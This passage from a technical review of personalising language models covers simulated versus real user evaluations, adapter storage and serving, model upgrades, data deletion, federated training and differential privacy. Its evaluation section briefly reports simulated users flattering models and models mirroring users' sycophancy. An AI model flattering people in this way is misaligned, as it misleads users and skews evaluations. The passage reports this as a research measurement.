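To compare two rankings of four models, they used Kendall's $\tau$. Four models form six pairs, and if the rankings agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

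$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. People are not perfectly consistent, so the team also compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings of the same conversations.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average $\tau$ | Same favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8 |
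| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3 |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25 |

A $\tau$ of 0.22 means agreeing on about 61% of pairs, compared with 78% for people's own ratings. But when averaged over all participants, the simulated results had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the human ones. Averaging removes errors about individuals as long as those errors don't all favour the same model. Both versions of the simulation ranked the two fine-tuned models highest, but the version given the real conversations put the pooled model ahead of P-DPO, reversing the small difference that the experiment was designed to measure.

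The simulated users also behaved differently from people. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed as best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, while people showed only a slight preference for the last. It avoided topics such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and its conversations for different participants resembled each other more than real ones did. It scored higher than people for flattering the models (3.4 out of 10, against 1.2) and for repeating details from its assigned profile (3.6 against 1.4). Repeating profile details could make personalisation look easier than it is, because it gives the model information that a real user might never mention.

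When real users became more sycophantic, the model tended to do the same, but when simulated users did, it tended to become less sycophantic. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a tendency for people and models to encourage each other's sycophancy.

GPT-4o is an old model and the team gave it a simple prompt, so newer simulators may do better. But other studies of "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people, also find them too uniform. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), the twins' answers about trust in health care clustered around the middle of the scale, while real people's were more spread out. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins matched people's average judgements of fairness but varied less, and that the twins' views on regulating prices followed political ideology more closely than people's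 did.

Simulated users can therefore help show whether a method improves on an untrained model on average, but they are poor evidence that it suits particular people. They are even weaker evidence when the method and the simulated user work from the same written profile, because the test then mostly measures whether the method follows that profile. In Li and colleagues' test on PRISM, for example, users simulated by GPT-4o favoured P-DPO over pooled DPO more clearly than the real participants in PRISM-X did, although the way the team counted ties may explain part of the difference.

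Newer studies sometimes add a human check, but it is often small and asks people to judge on someone else's behalf:

- In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers judged which answers better fitted a stated preference. Their majority verdict matched the model judge's on about 76% of single answers and 73% of tutoring conversations.
- *COPE* (2026) used one annotator, who judged 204 pairs for users known only from a description.
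- In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), the annotator was one of the researchers, following two assigned tastes in image captions.

Such checks can show that a model follows a description, but not that the person described would like the result. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a better design, in which some participants play an assigned persona and others choose by their own taste.

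### Which methods people accept

At the end of PRISM-X, participants rated six sources of information that an AI could use to personalise its answers. They scored each source from 0 to 100 on how useful it would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it.

| Source of information | Usefulness | Control | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 77 | 74 | 77 |
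| Ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Demographics | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Psychological characteristics | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 |

Participants preferred methods that use what they deliberately tell the AI. They thought their chat history would be nearly as useful as ratings but would give them much less control. P-DPO learns from ratings, one of the two sources they found most acceptable. However, these participants had chosen to return to a study that used their ratings, so they may be more comfortable with this than most people.

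## Storage, serving, privacy and deletion

Participants in PRISM-X preferred methods that leave them in control of their data. Where a system stores what it has learned about each person affects how much control the developer can offer and how much the system costs to run.

### The size of a user's data

An OPPU adapter has 4.19 million parameters, which take up about 8.4 MB per user at two bytes each. The table compares this with other things a developer might store; the sizes for text are rough.

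| Kept for each user | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Private adapter (OPPU) | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Ten learned vectors (P-DPO without the shared bank) | 82 kB | 82 GB |
| Eight comparisons as text, 250 tokens each | 8 kB | 8 GB |
| Written profile of 300 words | 2 kB | 2 GB |
| Code of eight numbers (LINEUP) | 16 bytes | 16 MB |

LINEUP also has shared parts, which take up about 151 MB regardless of the number of users. Sui and colleagues calculate that LINEUP takes up less total storage than OPPU once there are at least 17 users. The 16 bytes don't include the user's history, which LINEUP needs to choose adapters from its bank. Instead of the history, a developer could store the 32 scores that LINEUP computes from it, which would add 64 bytes.

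Many adapters are much bigger than OPPU's. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public adapters. For base models with 8 billion parameters, the median file was 160 MiB, or about half that in 16-bit precision. A million adapters at the 16-bit size would need about 84 TB. A large company can afford that much disk space, but the processors that run the model have far less memory.

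### Many adapters on one base model

A server can merge an adapter into the base weights, replacing $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$. This adds no work per token, but it ties up a whole copy of the model for one user. The alternative is to share the base weights and add each user's adapter separately:

$$h_i = W_0x_i + B_{u(i)}A_{u(i)}x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input to a layer from request $i$, and $u(i)$ is the user who sent it. The server computes $W_0x_i$ for the whole batch in one large multiplication. It then groups the requests by adapter and does the small multiplications for each group, so requests from Ines and Tom can be in the same batch.

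For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 64 adds only about 3% to the arithmetic. It adds a larger percentage to the response time, because its steps are small and must run in sequence. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that one adapter added 16% to the response time for single requests to Qwen3-8B with 16-bit base weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. The percentage rises because compressing the base model speeds up the large multiplication but not the adapter's steps. Merging the adapter into the base model isn't a good solution, because rounding the merged weights to 4 or 8 bits can erase a small update. Tran and Yu's software overlaps the two calculations, which cuts the extra time to 9–14% on H100 processors.

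Serving slows as the number of different adapters in a batch rises. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for batches of 256 requests to Llama 3.2 3B, each step took 21.9 milliseconds with 8 different adapters and 48.8 milliseconds with 128. If every user had a private adapter, a batch of this size could contain 256 of them.

Some of this overhead is avoidable. The standard software reserved enough computation for the entire batch for each adapter, even one with a single request, and fixing this cut the time spent on 128 adapters by 28%. LoRazor also stops using an adapter partway through an answer. Together, these changes allowed up to three times as many requests per second, with an average relative accuracy loss of 2.9%. But the adapters were for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Stopping early might do more harm when an adapter is meant to match a user's preferred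 tone or length.

Adapters also take up memory that the server could otherwise use for the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. If a thousand requests begin with the same instructions, a server with one shared model can process those instructions once and reuse the results. With private adapters, it generally has to process them again for each user.

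It is unclear how well current systems would cope with a million personal adapters. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems and found that the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten systems reported a test with 1,000 or more. In a deployment reported by one system's developers, five adapters received over 70% of requests. A server can keep five popular adapters in fast memory, but requests for personal adapters would probably be spread much more evenly.

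Requests with adapters also took longer in one commercial image service, averaging 39.2 seconds with one adapter and 23.6 seconds with none. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) attributes most of the difference to loading the adapter and merging its weights, although the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways.

### Examples in the prompt

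A user's comparisons take up little disk space but need far more memory in a prompt. Llama 3.1 8B keeps about 131 kB of intermediate results for every token, so eight comparisons of 250 tokens each occupy about 262 MB while the model answers, over 30 times as much as an OPPU adapter. The server must either process the comparisons again for each conversation or keep the results in memory between conversations. P-DPO's ten vectors occupy only ten token positions, or about 1.3 MB.

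Augenstein and colleagues compare ways of personalising a model on a phone. Putting the user's examples in the prompt needs almost no preparation but gives the slowest answers. Training an adapter for each user gives fast answers but needs the most computing per user. An adapter generated by a hypernetwork is just as fast to use and needs little computing per user, because the phone processes the examples only once. Most of the work is in training the hypernetwork, which the developer does once for all users.

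### Replacing the base model

Developers replace their base models often. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) count at least three changes to Apple's on-device model in the year or so to June 2026. An adapter trained for one model may not even load on the next. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 and a different vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost after model upgrades, using film tagging for 19 users. Falling back to the new model's general adapter lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. In an update that changed only the weights, the old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Retraining on each user's labelled history more than made up the loss, but the phone must keep that history.

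Heirloom can transfer an adapter without the labels. The phone runs the old personal model on the stored film descriptions and saves the probability it gives each tag. It then unloads the old model and trains an adapter for the new one to match those probabilities. This preserved the earlier accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of its battery. The old model could presumably rank pairs of answers for the new one in the same way, but Heirloom didn't test comparisons.

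Learned user vectors also stop working, because each one has a meaning only to the model it was trained with. But all users' vectors belong to the same space, so a developer can train one network to translate them:

$$p'_u = \Phi(p_u)$$

where $p_u$ is the old vector and $p'_u$ the new one. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, tried this on film and television ratings by about 30,000 people. Retraining every vector took 24 hours, while training the translator on 2,000 people took 29 minutes. When they trained it on everyone's data, the translated vectors predicted ratings slightly better than the retrained ones, with a typical error of 0.91 stars instead of 0.94. The developer still needs some users' ratings to train the translator.

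Each user's weights on shared reward features still work when the policy changes if the reward model stays the same, because it can score the new policy's answers. If the reward model changes too, the developer has to refit each user's weights, which is quick if the comparisons are still available.

Written profiles and stored comparisons carry over to a new model because any language model can read them, but they may lose some value. A summary written by PLUS might work less well with a reward model that wasn't trained alongside the summariser, and Ruth's choices between two old models' answers may be of little use for predicting her choices between a new model's answers.

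### Deleting a user

If Ruth's phone trains and stores her adapter, her comparisons never have to leave it, and deleting the adapter and her data removes everything the system learned from her. Augenstein and colleagues consider this kind of training infeasible on phones for the best on-device models, because training them takes much more memory than running them. Heirloom shows it is possible with a 4-billion-parameter model, at least on a recent phone.

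Ruth's adapter is still personal data even after she deletes the comparisons used to train it. Chen and colleagues found that personal models predicted a user's tags more accurately for films in the training data than for new films. An attacker could use such differences to infer which films were in someone's history (a membership inference attack). Heirloom also passes on what the old adapter learned from labels the user has since deleted. A short vector needs protection too, because in PPD's test a classifier could often narrow down which of 300 people a vector came from.

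Deletion is harder if Ruth's comparisons helped to train a shared model. The developer can erase her vector, but her choices also changed weights that everybody uses. The only certain way to remove the effect of her choices is to retrain the model without her comparisons. "Unlearning" methods try to approximate retraining by adjusting the existing weights, but it is hard to verify that they have removed the whole effect.

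Retraining may be practical if the shared part is small. Training PPD's added layers for one pass through the data took about two hours on eight processors, so a developer could retrain them every month without the data of people who had left. Retraining all the weights of a large assistant would take far more computation.

Shared weights can also carry information from one user to another. This is partly the purpose of sharing, since each user benefits from what others chose. But DPO raises the probability of the answers people preferred, and some of those answers may contain private details. If the model memorises these details, it could repeat them to someone else. It's unclear how often this happens with preference data.

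These problems depend on whose data went into the shared training. If a developer trains a user-conditioned model on volunteers' data and then serves Ruth as an unseen user, the shared weights contain nothing from her. Deleting her comparisons and her vector then removes her data as completely as deleting a private adapter would. But OPPU's private adapters sit on top of a shared adapter trained on other people's data, and removing that data is as hard as removing training data from a shared user-conditioned model.

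### Federated training and differential privacy

Federated training lets many users train one model without sending their data to a server. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, apply it to human feedback by repeating four steps:

1. The server sends the current weights to every client, which could be a phone or an organisation.
2. Each client $k$ trains the model for a few steps on its own data. Its reward is $R_k = R_k^0 + \lambda H_k$, where $R_k^0$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $H_k$ is the user's feedback and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts.
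3. Each client sends back only the change in its weights.
4. The server averages the changes and adds them to the shared model.

Fan and colleagues prove that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{L}{\mu T}\,(J^*-J_0) + \frac{G^2+s^2}{2\mu K} + \frac{L}{\mu}\,\lambda H_{\max}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $K$ is the number of clients, and $J^*$ and $J_0$ are the best and initial average rewards. $G$ and $s$ limit the size and noise of the gradients, $H_{\max}$ is the strongest possible feedback, and $L$ and $\mu$ describe the shape of the objective. More rounds shrink the first term and more clients shrink the second, but neither affects the third. The bound can therefore guarantee a small error only if the feedback has little influence, which is a weakness because the method is designed to learn from feedback. The proof also assumes that a policy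 with a small gradient is close to the best one, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

The experiments were small and used simulated feedback. With ten users of a film-rating site, accuracy at predicting high ratings rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds. In a second test, which was run only once, five clients trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, and the shared model earned about as much reward as one trained on all the data in one place.

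FedRLHF has no formal privacy guarantee, because a change in weights can reveal something about the data that produced it. It also doesn't solve deletion, because the shared model still learns from everyone. The server averages the changes, so Ines's and Tom's opposite tastes would tend to cancel out, as in pooled training, unless their devices kept some weights of their own.

Augenstein and colleagues suggest training in a secure enclave on a server, a protected area designed to keep even the server's operator from reading the data. This avoids training on phones, but the model can still memorise its training data.

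Fan and colleagues mention differential privacy as a possible addition. It limits how much any one person can affect the trained model. Let $M(\mathcal{D})$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and let $\mathcal{D}'$ be the same data without one user. For every set $S$ of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

$$P\big(M(\mathcal{D})\in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(\mathcal{D}')\in S\big) + \delta$$

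and the same with $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ swapped. With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, an attacker who sees the model can learn little about whether Ruth took part. This also makes deletion less pressing, because the model would probably have been much the same without her.

The usual way to achieve this is to shrink any user's gradient that is longer than some limit $C$, sum the gradients, add random noise, and divide by the number of users. The noise makes the model less accurate. If it has a standard deviation of $C$ for each of $d$ weights before the division, its typical length after dividing by $m$ users is $C\sqrt{d}/m$. For a shared adapter with 4.19 million weights, that is about $2C$ with 1,000 users per step and about $0.2C$ with 10,000, while the average gradient is at most $C$ long. Noise from different steps partly cancels out, but each extra step weakens the privacy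 guarantee.

People with unusual tastes are likely to lose the most from differential privacy. If Ruth is the only user who likes jokes, a model that hides whether she took part in training must also hide that anyone likes them. Differential privacy can't cover the part of the system that serves Ruth, because a personalised answer has to depend on her data. A developer could use it for the shared weights and keep Ruth's vector or adapter on her phone.

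### What products do in late 2026

The main assistants personalise by giving a shared model information about the user as context. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve an answer. Google describes a similar system for Gemini, Personal Intelligence, which works with every model users can currently choose. Supporting every model is easy when the personal information is text rather than an adapter.

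Anthropic turns on Claude's memory by default for individual plans. Gemini users, by contrast, have to choose to connect their apps, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Since August 2026, Claude's users have been able to view, edit and delete memories by topic, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports. Claude doesn't remember sensitive subjects such as health or religion unless the user allows it. Even then, it doesn't store criminal history, immigration status or government ID numbers, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

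Deleting text is simpler than removing its influence from a model's weights, but it can still take several steps. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat and any file that contains the fact, and disconnect any app that holds it. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

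Personal data can also reach the shared weights. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off, and deleting a memory later doesn't undo training that used it. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* states that Gemini doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but Google does train on what it calls "limited info".

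Apple let app developers add their own adapters to its on-device model, though these were for tasks rather than individual people. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter took up about 160 MB, and developers had to train a new one for every version of the model. A developer who asked about the 2026 operating systems in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told that Apple no longer supports adapters.
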